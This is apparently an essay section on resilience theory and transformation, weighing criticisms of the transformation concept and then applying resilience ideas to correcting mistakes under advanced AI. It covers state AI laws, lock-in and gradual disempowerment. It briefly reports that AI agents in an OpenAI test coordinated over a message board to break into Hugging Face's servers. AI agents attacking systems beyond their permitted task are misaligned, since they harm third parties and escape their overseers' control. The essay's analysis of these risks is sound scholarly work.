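A useful assessment would therefore start with a particular change, such as closing a third of a district's irrigation channels within 15 years. The assessors would write down what counts as success and over what area, so that nobody could redefine the transformation later. They would then need only a few indicators, concentrated on what separates transforming from coping:

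- **Alternatives:** how many other livelihoods or practices people have tried at a working scale, and with what results
- **Authority:** whether anyone has the legal power to change the relevant rights and rules, and who could block the change
- **Money:** how much of the budget for the coming years is free, and how much is tied to debts and contracts for the old system
- **Losses:** whether there is a credible way to compensate or retrain the people who would lose out
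- **Organization:** whether a network exists that could carry out the change without depending on those who profit from the present system

An assessor can check several of these in laws, budgets and trial reports. The Goulburn-Broken in 2009 would have scored low on alternatives, and its catchment authority low on legal power. But the list is partly based on cases like this one, so it needs testing on others.

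Assessors should score willingness to change separately and update that score more often than the others. They should also score general resilience separately, because the transformation indicators are worth collecting only if they predict something that general resilience doesn't. At least two assessors should score each place independently and publish how often they disagree.

To test the set, researchers could score many regions under similar pressure, publish the scores before anything happens, and record every window of opportunity, including unused ones. People who had not seen the scores would later decide which regions had transformed.

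The study would have to be large. In the earlier example with 100 regions, five of the ten high-scoring regions with a window transformed, compared with one of the ten low-scoring ones. Even if the index had no predictive value, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 200 regions and the same rates, ten of 20 high-scoring regions would transform, compared with two of 20 low-scoring ones, and the probability of a gap that wide arising by chance would fall to about one in 70.

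Researchers could get a first answer sooner by choosing fisheries or farming regions that went through a crisis decades ago and scoring them using only documents from before it began. Informal groups would be hard to find in such documents, so the scores might miss the kind of networks that mattered in Chile and Kristianstad. Castán Broto and colleagues finished coding their database of 400 city initiatives in early 2017, and nearly ten years later researchers could also check whether the few initiatives that met many criteria led to more lasting change than the rest.

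## What are the main objections to calls for transformation?

Critics say calls for transformation use the word too loosely, burden people who did little to cause the problem, leave people no room to refuse, and describe societies as if they were ecosystems. Some objections apply only to how governments and researchers use the concept, while others apply to the theory itself.

### The most official call

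The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on nature for governments. In Namibia in December 2024, its member governments (147, according to IPBES) approved its assessment of transformative change. The published summary, *The thematic assessment report on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss* (2025), defines transformative change as "fundamental, system-wide shifts in views, structures and practices". Views are ways of thinking, structures are ways of organizing and governing, and practices are ways of behaving.

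IPBES argues that such change is necessary because conservation, despite many successes, has not stopped nature's decline worldwide. It names three underlying causes: people's disconnection from nature and their domination of it and of each other, the concentration of power and wealth, and the priority given to short-term, individual and material gains. It proposes four principles to guide the response: equity and justice, pluralism and inclusion, respectful relationships with nature, and adaptive learning. Its strategies range from protecting valuable places to reforming industries, economies, governments and social values. IPBES cites an estimate that waiting ten years would double the cost of halting and reversing biodiversity loss.

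Like resilience researchers, IPBES accepts that a transformation can be harmful, since it counts the Industrial Revolution as a transformative change that contributed to nature's decline. Its principles apply to deliberate change towards "a just and sustainable world".

The assessment team collected 391 case studies and found that many of the initiatives had benefited people and nature within a decade. However, the team chose initiatives for their transformative potential, so the collection cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Initiatives that addressed more of the indirect causes of biodiversity loss had more positive outcomes. Addressing more causes may have produced those outcomes, but a project with more aims also has more results to report.

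### A word for almost any change

Kelman (2016), in *Transforming transformation*, complained that definitions of the word were rampant and sometimes almost mutually exclusive. Drawing partly on Giuseppe Feola's 2015 review of the competing concepts, Blythe, Silver and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark Side of Transformation*, distinguished four approaches. In the first, researchers study transitions to low-carbon technology, and in the second, changes in the feedbacks between people and ecosystems. In the third, they look for development paths that balance human needs, justice and ecological limits. In the fourth, transformative adaptation, they challenge the social and political structures that make people vulnerable. If a power company replaces its coal plants with wind farms but still cuts off the same poor households, researchers who take the first approach may call this a transformation,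 while those who take the fourth may see little change.

IPBES's category of "transformative potential" can include actions that preserve an existing system. IPBES analyzed 2,802 protests and other mobilizations against environmental threats between 1992 and 2023. It classed the outcomes of 54% as reforms and 27% as regressive, a category that includes violence against activists. The other 19% had "transformative potential", which includes canceling a harmful project or even suspending it temporarily. But villagers who stop a mine may keep their farms and fisheries exactly as they were. In resilience theory, this is adaptability, because the villagers have protected the existing system from a forced transformation.

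IPBES replies that a strict division between incremental and transformative change is misleading, because small changes can spread if they address underlying causes. This claim is reasonable but hard to test. Nobody can tell whether a small project started a transformation until much later, and by then supporters of the claim can point to whichever projects happened to spread.

The term "transformation" is also easy to misuse because its meaning is loose. Blythe and her co-authors give the example of South Africa, where Jacob Zuma made "radical economic transformation" the core of his program in his last years as president. A team of South African researchers concluded in 2017 that the phrase was a smokescreen for a political elite using the state to enrich itself. The ocean economy is a less clear-cut case. In 2012 the UN Development Programme argued that $5 billion over 10 to 20 years could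 attract several hundred billion dollars of investment and transform ocean markets. But the World Forum of Fisher Peoples, which represents small-scale fishers, called one such investment, the protection of mangroves for the carbon they store, a false solution that undermined fishers' rights.

Some researchers have tried to make the language more precise. In *Transformative research for sustainability*, Horcea-Milcu, Dorresteijn and colleagues (2024) list six characteristics of transformative research to keep "transformative" from becoming token language. These include working with local people and trying to bring about change as well as study it. The list helps a funding agency decide what to call a research project, but it does not help anyone decide whether a fishery has transformed, because the paper leaves the meaning of "transformation" outside its scope and borrows an earlier IPBES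 definition.

The objection that transformation is too vague applies mostly to how people use the concept. A government that had to name the feedbacks it meant to replace would find it harder to present business as usual as transformation. But the concept itself is vague to the extent that resilience researchers cannot agree on what makes up a system's identity.

### Who pays for the change

Blythe and colleagues identify five risks in the way people talk about transformation in policy and practice. Such talk can shift burdens onto vulnerable people, present business as usual under a new label, overlook differences between social groups, leave no room for people who refuse to transform, and lose legitimacy by neglecting power. They do not direct this criticism at the academic concept, and several of them also study transformations, including Michele-Lee Moore, who helped develop the three-phase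 account.

The first of these burdens is the work of adapting. Foresight, a British government project, suggested in 2011 that migration could be a "transformational" adaptation to environmental change and a very effective way to build long-term resilience. This is sometimes true for the people who move, but the geographers Jon Barnett and Saffron O'Neill would rather call such migration an impact of climate change than an opportunity. Presenting it as an opportunity also draws attention away from those who caused the emissions. People may also be unable to pay for the move, like the residents of Alaskan villages that had wanted to relocate for years.

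The benefits of transformation can be just as uneven. Blythe and her co-authors cite research that found Eko Atlantic City, a coastal project in Nigeria, would change who was exposed to risk and further marginalize some groups, although its supporters presented it as good for everyone. Nature tourism can also favor educated newcomers over local farmers, hunters and fishers.

Suppose a town of 100 households moves inland. Seventy households that own land gain $3,000 a year each, and 30 that rent lose $4,000 each. The town gains $90,000 a year, so the owners could fully compensate the tenants and still come out ahead, but a net gain doesn't guarantee that they will. A council that reports only the total would be accurate but would omit the main political question of who gains and who loses.

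Resettlement can leave people much worse off, as it did 300 families in Zimbabwe. The government moved them onto former wildlife ranches near the Shashe and Limpopo rivers as part of land reform, not climate adaptation. Based on what a household needed, researchers estimated that the land could support only about 94 families. Drought was partly to blame for the families' livestock losses, but the water and fencing that the government failed to deliver might have limited their hardship. A planned move away from a rising sea could fail in the same way if officials track how many families they move but not what those families have to live on.

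These are objections to particular policies. A change can make people poorer and still count as a transformation, and Moore and her colleagues warned in 2014 that a transformation might make some conditions worse. IPBES also accepts that there will be winners and losers, and that not everyone will benefit in the short term. It offers principles for dealing with this, but no rule for how much loss is acceptable or who must bear it.

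### People who refuse

IPBES lists 20 barriers to transformative change. One is the perceived risk of change, both for people who would lose their privileges and for vulnerable people who fear that their lives will become even less secure. Calling a fear a barrier makes it easy to treat the fear as something to overcome rather than a reason to reconsider the plan.

Refusing to transform can be a considered position. Pacific island nations have used international forums to resist relocation and to argue that the countries responsible for carbon emissions should change instead. After Hurricane Katrina, the lawyer Tracie Washington put up posters in New Orleans asking officials to stop calling her resilient, because the word implied that they could do something else to her. People whom officials praise as agents of transformation could make much the same complaint.

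Powerful groups also refuse change. Blythe and her co-authors mention established coal, gas and nuclear interests in Britain that have resisted renewable energy. A rule that always respected refusal would give such companies a veto. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask who bears the consequences. A family that stays on an eroding coast takes most of the risk itself, although others may have to pay for its rescue. A coal company passes most of the damage on to other people.

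IPBES leaves some room for people to refuse transformation. It holds that many Indigenous Peoples and local communities already have views and practices that fit its principles and do not need to change. This does little for others who object, such as a dairy farmer who wants to keep farming.

One objection to the concept itself is that the case for transforming depends on someone judging correctly that the old system has become untenable. Researchers who knew the Goulburn-Broken catchment well concluded in 2009 that it needed to transform, but it has kept its irrigation economy. People who refuse to transform may be defending their interests, or they may have judged the risk better than the experts.

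### Do societies have thresholds?

*Why resilience is unappealing to social science* (Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues, 2015) raises a more basic objection. (Lennart Olsson, who led this work at Lund University, is not the Per Olsson who studied Kristianstad.) It examines the core ideas that cause tension between resilience theory and the social sciences, including systems and their boundaries, equilibria and thresholds, feedbacks, self-organization and function.

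A social scientist might object to the term "function." An irrigation channel functions well for the farmers who use it and badly for a floodplain community that needs the water. Someone who says the system has kept its function has already chosen one group's interests over the other's. "Self-organization" can also mislead, because a village may seem to organize itself when its largest landowner makes the decisions.

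The Zimbabwean wildlife ranches are strong evidence for the critics. They had seemed resilient until land reform ended them. A model of grass, wildlife and tourist income would not have shown the danger, because it came from a conflict over who owned the land.

The objection is weaker where a threshold is physical. In the Goulburn-Broken, a high water table brings salt to plant roots regardless of what farmers believe or who holds power. The charge that resilience researchers assume equilibrium is also only partly fair, since Holling developed the concept of resilience as an alternative to studying populations near equilibrium. Researchers should not assume that a debt, a price or a public attitude has a threshold because lakes have them, and should examine each case separately.

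Abel and colleagues replied directly in their study of the Murray-Darling Basin. They had applied resilience theory with Indigenous, farming and conservation groups, and the experience convinced them that the concepts of systems, equilibria, feedbacks and thresholds were useful. They added that their process could not, and should not, impose these ideas on anyone unwilling. This is a good answer to the fear that experts will force a foreign vocabulary on people. But their conviction is limited evidence that the concepts suit societies, because they were judging their own work and did not report what the groups thought of the concepts.

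### Conflict and power

Critics also say that resilience researchers ignore power. Hahn and Nykvist (2017) tested this in *Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?* by coding 183 papers on the resilience of social-ecological systems. Hahn had earlier led one of the Kristianstad studies. In 51% of the papers, adaptability was autonomous, meaning that the system organized itself or simulated people followed preset preferences. In about a third, real people pursued their own strategies.

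The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) presents this as proof that resilience research is not blind to power or conflict. The centre, which employed Hahn and has promoted the theory for years, reads the results too generously. They refute the claim that all resilience researchers leave out human intentions, but also show that about half the papers did. A second search covered 798 papers published from 2001 to 2015. Only 44 mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords, while 198 mentioned "transform". The measure is crude because an author can analyze land rights without using the word "power", and "power" can also mean electricity. Still, far more papers showed an interest in transformation than an explicit interest in who would control it.

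*Exploring transformative processes at the intersections of land, water and livelihoods* (2023) takes up the criticism by examining learning, agency, power and structure in a land restoration project in South Africa's Tsitsa River catchment. It follows a senior government official and a local woman whom the project employed to monitor river sediment. Both accounts show how a restoration project can change a person's position. But the researchers worked on the project themselves, and two careers are weak evidence that a catchment is transforming.

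Another reply is to combine three theoretical approaches, as Ian Scoones and colleagues proposed in 2020. *Transformative pathways for social networks to navigate towards a nature-positive society* (Westerink, Nel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them. Structural approaches focus on how markets and governments constrain change, systemic approaches on links between people, technology and ecosystems, and enabling approaches on people's capacity to organize from below. In an irrigation district, researchers taking a structural approach would ask who owns the water rights, those taking a systemic approach would ask how pumping affects the water table, and those taking an enabling approach would ask whether people without water rights can make themselves heard.

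Combining the approaches answers much of Lennart Olsson's criticism, because researchers do not have to explain land ownership with a model built for lakes. But it does not settle what to do when the approaches disagree. If water law blocks any serious change, a structural researcher may think a local trial is a waste of time, while a systemic researcher may think it is the necessary first step.

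Westerink and colleagues also answer the charge that transformation research relies too much on consensus. They argue that networks should be able to collaborate with willing partners, challenge powerful ones to take responsibility, and disrupt harmful practices through lawsuits or nonviolent protest. But companies can use collaboration for greenwashing, a public challenge can alienate people whose help the network needs later, and disruption can increase unrest. The campaign for Canada's Great Bear Rainforest fits this advice because environmental groups first made the timber companies lose several contracts and then negotiated with them.

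The IPBES analysis of mobilizations offers some broader support, because people succeeded more often when they acted early and used several tactics, including litigation. That may partly be because a mine is easier to stop before it is built. The three ways of working are still untested, since 15 researchers developed them from the literature in eight online workshops. These methods also assume a network that has already agreed on its goal, so they help more with defeating opponents than with finding out whether those opponents have valid objections.

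## Which capacity would correcting civilizational mistakes under advanced AI require?

Correcting a civilizational mistake mainly requires adaptability while the institutions that notice and correct errors still work, and transformability once they have failed. A civilizational mistake is a large-scale error in values, institutions or technology that persists, as slavery did for thousands of years. Advanced AI could help people discover such mistakes sooner, but it could also make them harder to correct. Most AI researchers do not use the terms adaptability and transformability, so matching these capacities to their arguments is an inference from resilience theory.

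Mistakes differ in what people have to do to correct them.

| What correction takes | AI example | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a rule | A reporting law misses a serious incident | Adaptability |
| Leaving an entrenched regime | Chatbots and their users keep reinforcing the same false belief | Adaptability in the 2004 version, transformability in the 2010 version |
| Rebuilding the institutions that notice and correct errors | Governments stop depending on their citizens' work and taxes | Transformability |

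The table does not rank mistakes by harm, since a badly written rule can allow a disaster. It also leaves open who decides what counts as a mistake. Ranchers and their neighbors in the Savé Valley would have disagreed about that, and so would people with different hopes for AI.

### Adjusting a rule

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models to report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

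In July 2026, a serious incident fell outside SB 53, California's first AI safety law. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Pho (2026), in the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that a state emergency official told a hearing that August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company then asked the state to strengthen it.

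New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new state office can make further rules. The attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

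A shorter deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because deadlines apply only to incidents that count as critical. New York took some of its key definitions from California, so its law may have a similar gap. Legislators can close such a gap without changing who governs AI, so closing it is a matter of adaptability. Both states planned for revisions. California's Department of Technology may advise legislators on which companies the law should cover, and New York's office must recommend any needed updates in a yearly report from 2028.

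This process may be too slow. Suppose an incident in early 2027 reveals a gap. The first yearly report mentions it in 2028, legislators amend the law that year, and the new rule applies from early 2029. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every six months, they could complete tasks 16 times as long by then. The office could act sooner through its own rulemaking power. Outsiders will find it harder to press for changes, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law and the yearly report contains only anonymized, aggregated information.

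### Leaving an entrenched regime

A false belief can become entrenched when people and AI models keep passing it back and forth. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines how this could happen with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly on what users write and prefer. Users then become more confident because they treat a chatbot's answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions. Developers train the next version on these strengthened opinions.

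In the mathematical version, one AI model and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making new measurements, which contain random errors, and combines them with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines its own measurements with the users' estimates. Write *λ*₁ for the weight that the AI gives to each user's estimate and *λ*₂ for the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each time an opinion travels from the users to the AI and back, its total weight changes by the factor

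*R* = (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

If *R* is 1 or less, the group's estimate approaches the truth. If *R* is greater than 1, early opinions gain weight exponentially and new measurements cannot outweigh them. With 100 users, *R* exceeds 1 if both weights are just over 0.1. After 100 round trips, an opinion has less than 0.003% of its original weight if *R* = 0.9, and almost 14,000 times its original weight if *R* = 1.1.

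In resilience theory, mutual trust would be called a controlling variable here, and *R* = 1 a threshold. But the result is weaker than "lock-in" suggests, because Qiu and his co-authors prove that the group will settle on a wrong value, not that it will be far wrong. If the users' early errors are independent, they largely cancel out and the group may settle very close to the truth, but an error that most users share from the start would not cancel out.

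Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, yet their equations imply that it lasts only while *R* stays above 1. If *R* falls from 1.1 to 0.9, an opinion that gained weight for 100 round trips returns to its original weight after about 90 more. This is a long delay rather than hysteresis. Recovery is difficult in practice because people who are confident and all agree have little reason to start trusting the AI less.

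The researchers also ran simulations in which a language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had instructed the simulated people to consult the authority, and did not test how they would respond to new evidence from outside. The simulations therefore show how a feedback loop could work, but provide little evidence of how often one occurs among real people.

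For real-world evidence, Qiu and his co-authors used a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Overall, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The results for model updates were more consistent. By the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three updates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

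Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. Their data record what people wrote about, which only roughly indicates what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same religious text every week may have become a more devoted student without becoming more dogmatic.

If such a feedback loop takes hold, developers could weaken it by training models on evidence that does not come from users, and users could weaken it by checking important answers elsewhere. This would be a regime shift under the three-way version of the boundary, because the same people would still be using the same kind of technology.

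### Rebuilding the means of correction

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a mistake that would damage people's ability to correct other mistakes. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labor and judgment, so they eventually fail if they neglect basic human needs. If AI replaces most of that labor and judgment, both sources of influence weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

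In the economy, for example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they work. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

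Governments could lose a similar reason to listen. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops all work for a month costs it about $6.7 billion. If AI profits replace most wages, so that wage taxes bring in only $10 billion, the same strike costs it about $0.8 billion, and AI systems keep most of the economy running during it.

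Kulveit and his co-authors give several reasons why people might not stop this process. Companies that keep humans in charge of every decision may lose to competitors that do not. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which makes AI more necessary. Companies that profit from AI can spend money to influence politics and public opinion. Economic growth may also hide the problem, because people can become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. The steady trout catches in Lake Michigan similarly hid the stock's loss of resilience.

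*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful because customers who lose their wages cannot buy what AI companies sell, and voters angry about losing their jobs can restrict AI while their votes still count. But an interruption would help only if people used it to change course.

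Labor may also matter less to democracy than the argument implies. Norway has remained a democracy although oil provides much of its government's revenue. However, it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. The example suggests that having strong institutions before oil revenue arrives helps.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials would have less and less reason to enforce rules that protect people, so better rules would not be enough. Citizens would need new sources of influence to replace the ones that came from their work. For example, they might own a large share of AI companies through a public fund or have a legal veto over certain decisions. This would be a transformation, since it would change the feedbacks that keep governments and companies responsive. Kulveit and colleagues make some proposals but emphasize that nobody has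 a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

### How long a mistake could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make some institutions almost permanent. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do.) Human institutions change when leaders die, successors want something different, members rebel or enemies invade. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally, copy the systems that pursue them, and replace any copy that changes. If the world's main powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it might pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

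Keeping several copies of a set of goals makes permanent accidental damage very unlikely. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of damage each year, and that damaged copies can be repaired as long as most of the others are intact. With three copies, most are damaged in about one year out of 3,400. With seven, this happens about once in 2.9 million years. But the calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A flaw in the original design would be present in every copy, so an unexpected event could make them all fail together.

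Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Their argument depends on people learning to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he lists it among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his treatment of it hand-wavy. The 2022 report is more thorough, but it still describes institutions that nobody has built.

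In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares a society's values to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools, and warns that AI could lock in the values of whoever controls it. He therefore wants the world to keep a variety of cultures and political systems so that people can continue to compare them. He recognizes the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free debate, to prevent anyone from locking in their values.

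In resilience theory, a locked-in world of this kind would be an extreme case of an undesirable but very resilient system. Its people would have almost no transformability left, so they would need to transform the system before it locked in. MacAskill's paradox also reduces the conflict between building resilience and transforming, because the institutions most worth protecting are those that allow people to replace the others.

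### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience as the main strategy for governing it. Their definition of resilience, taken from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, is the ecological definition applied to a society.

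Narayanan and Kapoor divide their proposals into four groups. The first protects foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets. The second builds expertise, research and transparency, and the third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. The fourth group includes openly available models, more competition, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

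They oppose most attempts to limit powerful AI to a few organizations. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce as the cost of building AI falls, and that a single flaw could affect everyone if many services relied on the same model. They also doubt that governments can weigh costs and benefits using estimated probabilities of catastrophe, because no comparable past events exist to base them on.

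In a related proposal, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or remedy the damage. For election manipulation, that could mean punishing people who use AI to impersonate candidates, warning voters about fake recordings, and rerunning an election if the fakes decided it. The paper argues for adaptation because controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them. It predates the largest recent advances, and this reason has since become more relevant.

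These proposals suit mistakes that people can correct by adjusting rules, but they are less helpful if the system they protect is itself the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience as the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and does not mention transforming. It also describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) comes closer to resilience theory because it notes the tension between coping and transforming, which it describes as relevant to advanced AI.

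*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's gradual early effects do not prove that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, since a less predictable technology makes good defenses more important. This is a fair point about incident reports and better security, which are needed even if change is not slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor's more controversial proposals depend on their forecast of slow change.

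Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that AI systems would have to work well in less critical settings before anyone trusted them with important decisions. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, during a test, so a trial can itself cause harm. The outside investigation that followed did help people learn from the failure, and it is the kind of measure Narayanan and Kapoor favor.

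### Small steps and where they fail

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted reformers to tackle specific evils with limited changes and to compare the results with what they expected. If a government rebuilds a whole society at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Leaders committed to a grand plan also tend to silence the critics who could tell them it is failing.

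The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion from studying how officials make decisions. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials never know enough to compare every possible policy, and that they do better by considering only small changes to existing policy, because experience helps them predict the effects and they can correct errors fairly quickly. In a later article, he added that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy faster than a rare large one.

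*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma for governments regulating AI. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report supports laws like SB 53 as a way out, because they require companies to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better rules.

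In 1964, the policy scholar Yehezkel Dror argued that Lindblom's method works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. The first condition may hold for now, but AI is rapidly changing both the problems that governments face and the tools they have.

Small steps can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse. Suppose a hospital system replaces a tenth of its radiologists with AI each year. After the first year, it could hire them back. By the sixth, students have stopped choosing radiology and some training programs have closed, so restoring the profession might take a decade. Each decision looked reversible when the managers made it. To avoid this, they would have to review the total effect from time to time and decide in advance how many human specialists to keep.

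Gradual reform also depends on people being able to criticize a policy and remove those responsible for it. Popper therefore accepted violence against a tyranny that made peaceful reform impossible, but only to create conditions in which it could work. The same reasoning supports treating the means of correction differently from other policies under AI. A government can experiment with a reporting deadline, but it should be much more careful about experiments that could leave citizens unable to vote it out.

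### From regions to the whole world

The regional cases are an imperfect guide to changes on this scale, partly because a region can get help from outside. Chile's fishers could turn to a national legislature, Kristianstad used money from the Swedish government and the EU, and Australia's federal government compensated fishers on the Great Barrier Reef. A civilization that needs to transform has no larger system to supply money, expertise or a refuge.

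States can still learn from one another. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, much as fishing villages copied the early reserves in Chile. However, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so comparing them would reveal little about very different approaches. Even this limited variety may not last, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also give the federal government a new power to stop dangerous models. If that power worked, it might be worth losing the variety among states, but a mistake in the federal law would affect every state at once.

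People would probably have less time, too. In Chile, eight years passed between the first trial area and the first official management area. Preparing the new zones for the Great Barrier Reef took about six. If AI substantially changed the economy within five years, people working at the same pace would finish after the conditions they had planned for were gone.

There may also be only one window of opportunity. Suppose that reformers have an even chance of success each time a window opens. Over three windows, they have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and reformers with only one window would have to prepare much better to match those odds. If lock-in is impossible or very unlikely, though, more windows will open, and rushing through a poorly tested reform could do more harm than waiting.

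AI could offset some of these disadvantages by making alternatives easier to design and test. A shortage of tested alternatives was one of the main obstacles in the Goulburn-Broken catchment. With AI, a small group could draft 50 versions of a water market or a voting rule and look for weaknesses in each. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google already uses language models to find flaws in open-source software, and reformers might search draft laws for loopholes in a similar way.

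Faster design does not speed up every part of a trial. Loco took three to five years to recover on the Chilean coast, and people also need time to decide whether they trust a new institution. Simulations can also mislead. The simulated people in Qiu and colleagues' experiment all drifted towards extreme opinions, so a policy that works on them may not work on real people. If every government tested its reforms with the same few AI models, they might all overlook the same problem.

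### What the answer depends on

The capacity people need most therefore depends on how much influence they keep as AI spreads. This conclusion combines the AI arguments with resilience theory, and none of the researchers puts it this way.

If AI spreads slowly enough for legislators, courts and voters to keep up, adaptability should be enough to correct most mistakes. Governments can lower a reporting threshold, compensate workers or ban a harmful use, and try something else if that fails. Correcting even an entrenched belief does not require new institutions as long as researchers can still challenge it and people have reasons to listen.

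If AI weakens the institutions that correct mistakes, people will need transformability while they still have influence. If they wait until adaptation has clearly failed, they might no longer be able to transform. But experts can also call for transformation too soon, as the mistimed warning in Australia illustrates. A sensible approach is to rely on adaptation for now while preparing alternatives and agreeing on what would justify using them.

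Adaptation pathways offer a way to set such a trigger. Suppose that wage taxes provide 80% of a government's revenue, and that citizens lose most of their leverage when that share drops below 30%. A public fund that would give them a new source of influence takes ten years to set up. If the share falls by 4 percentage points a year, it reaches 30% after 12.5 years, so the government has to start on the fund by the time the share has fallen to 70%. If the share falls by 10 points a year, it reaches 30% in five years, so the government has to start at least five years before the decline begins.

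Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would lie, so a government should not rely on one indicator. It could also track how long it takes to change a rule after a serious incident, and whether regulators can check a company's claims without depending on that company's AI. Some preparations would be useful even if the danger never arrived. Regulators could hire people who can test AI models themselves, and one state or country could try a public fund before others needed it.
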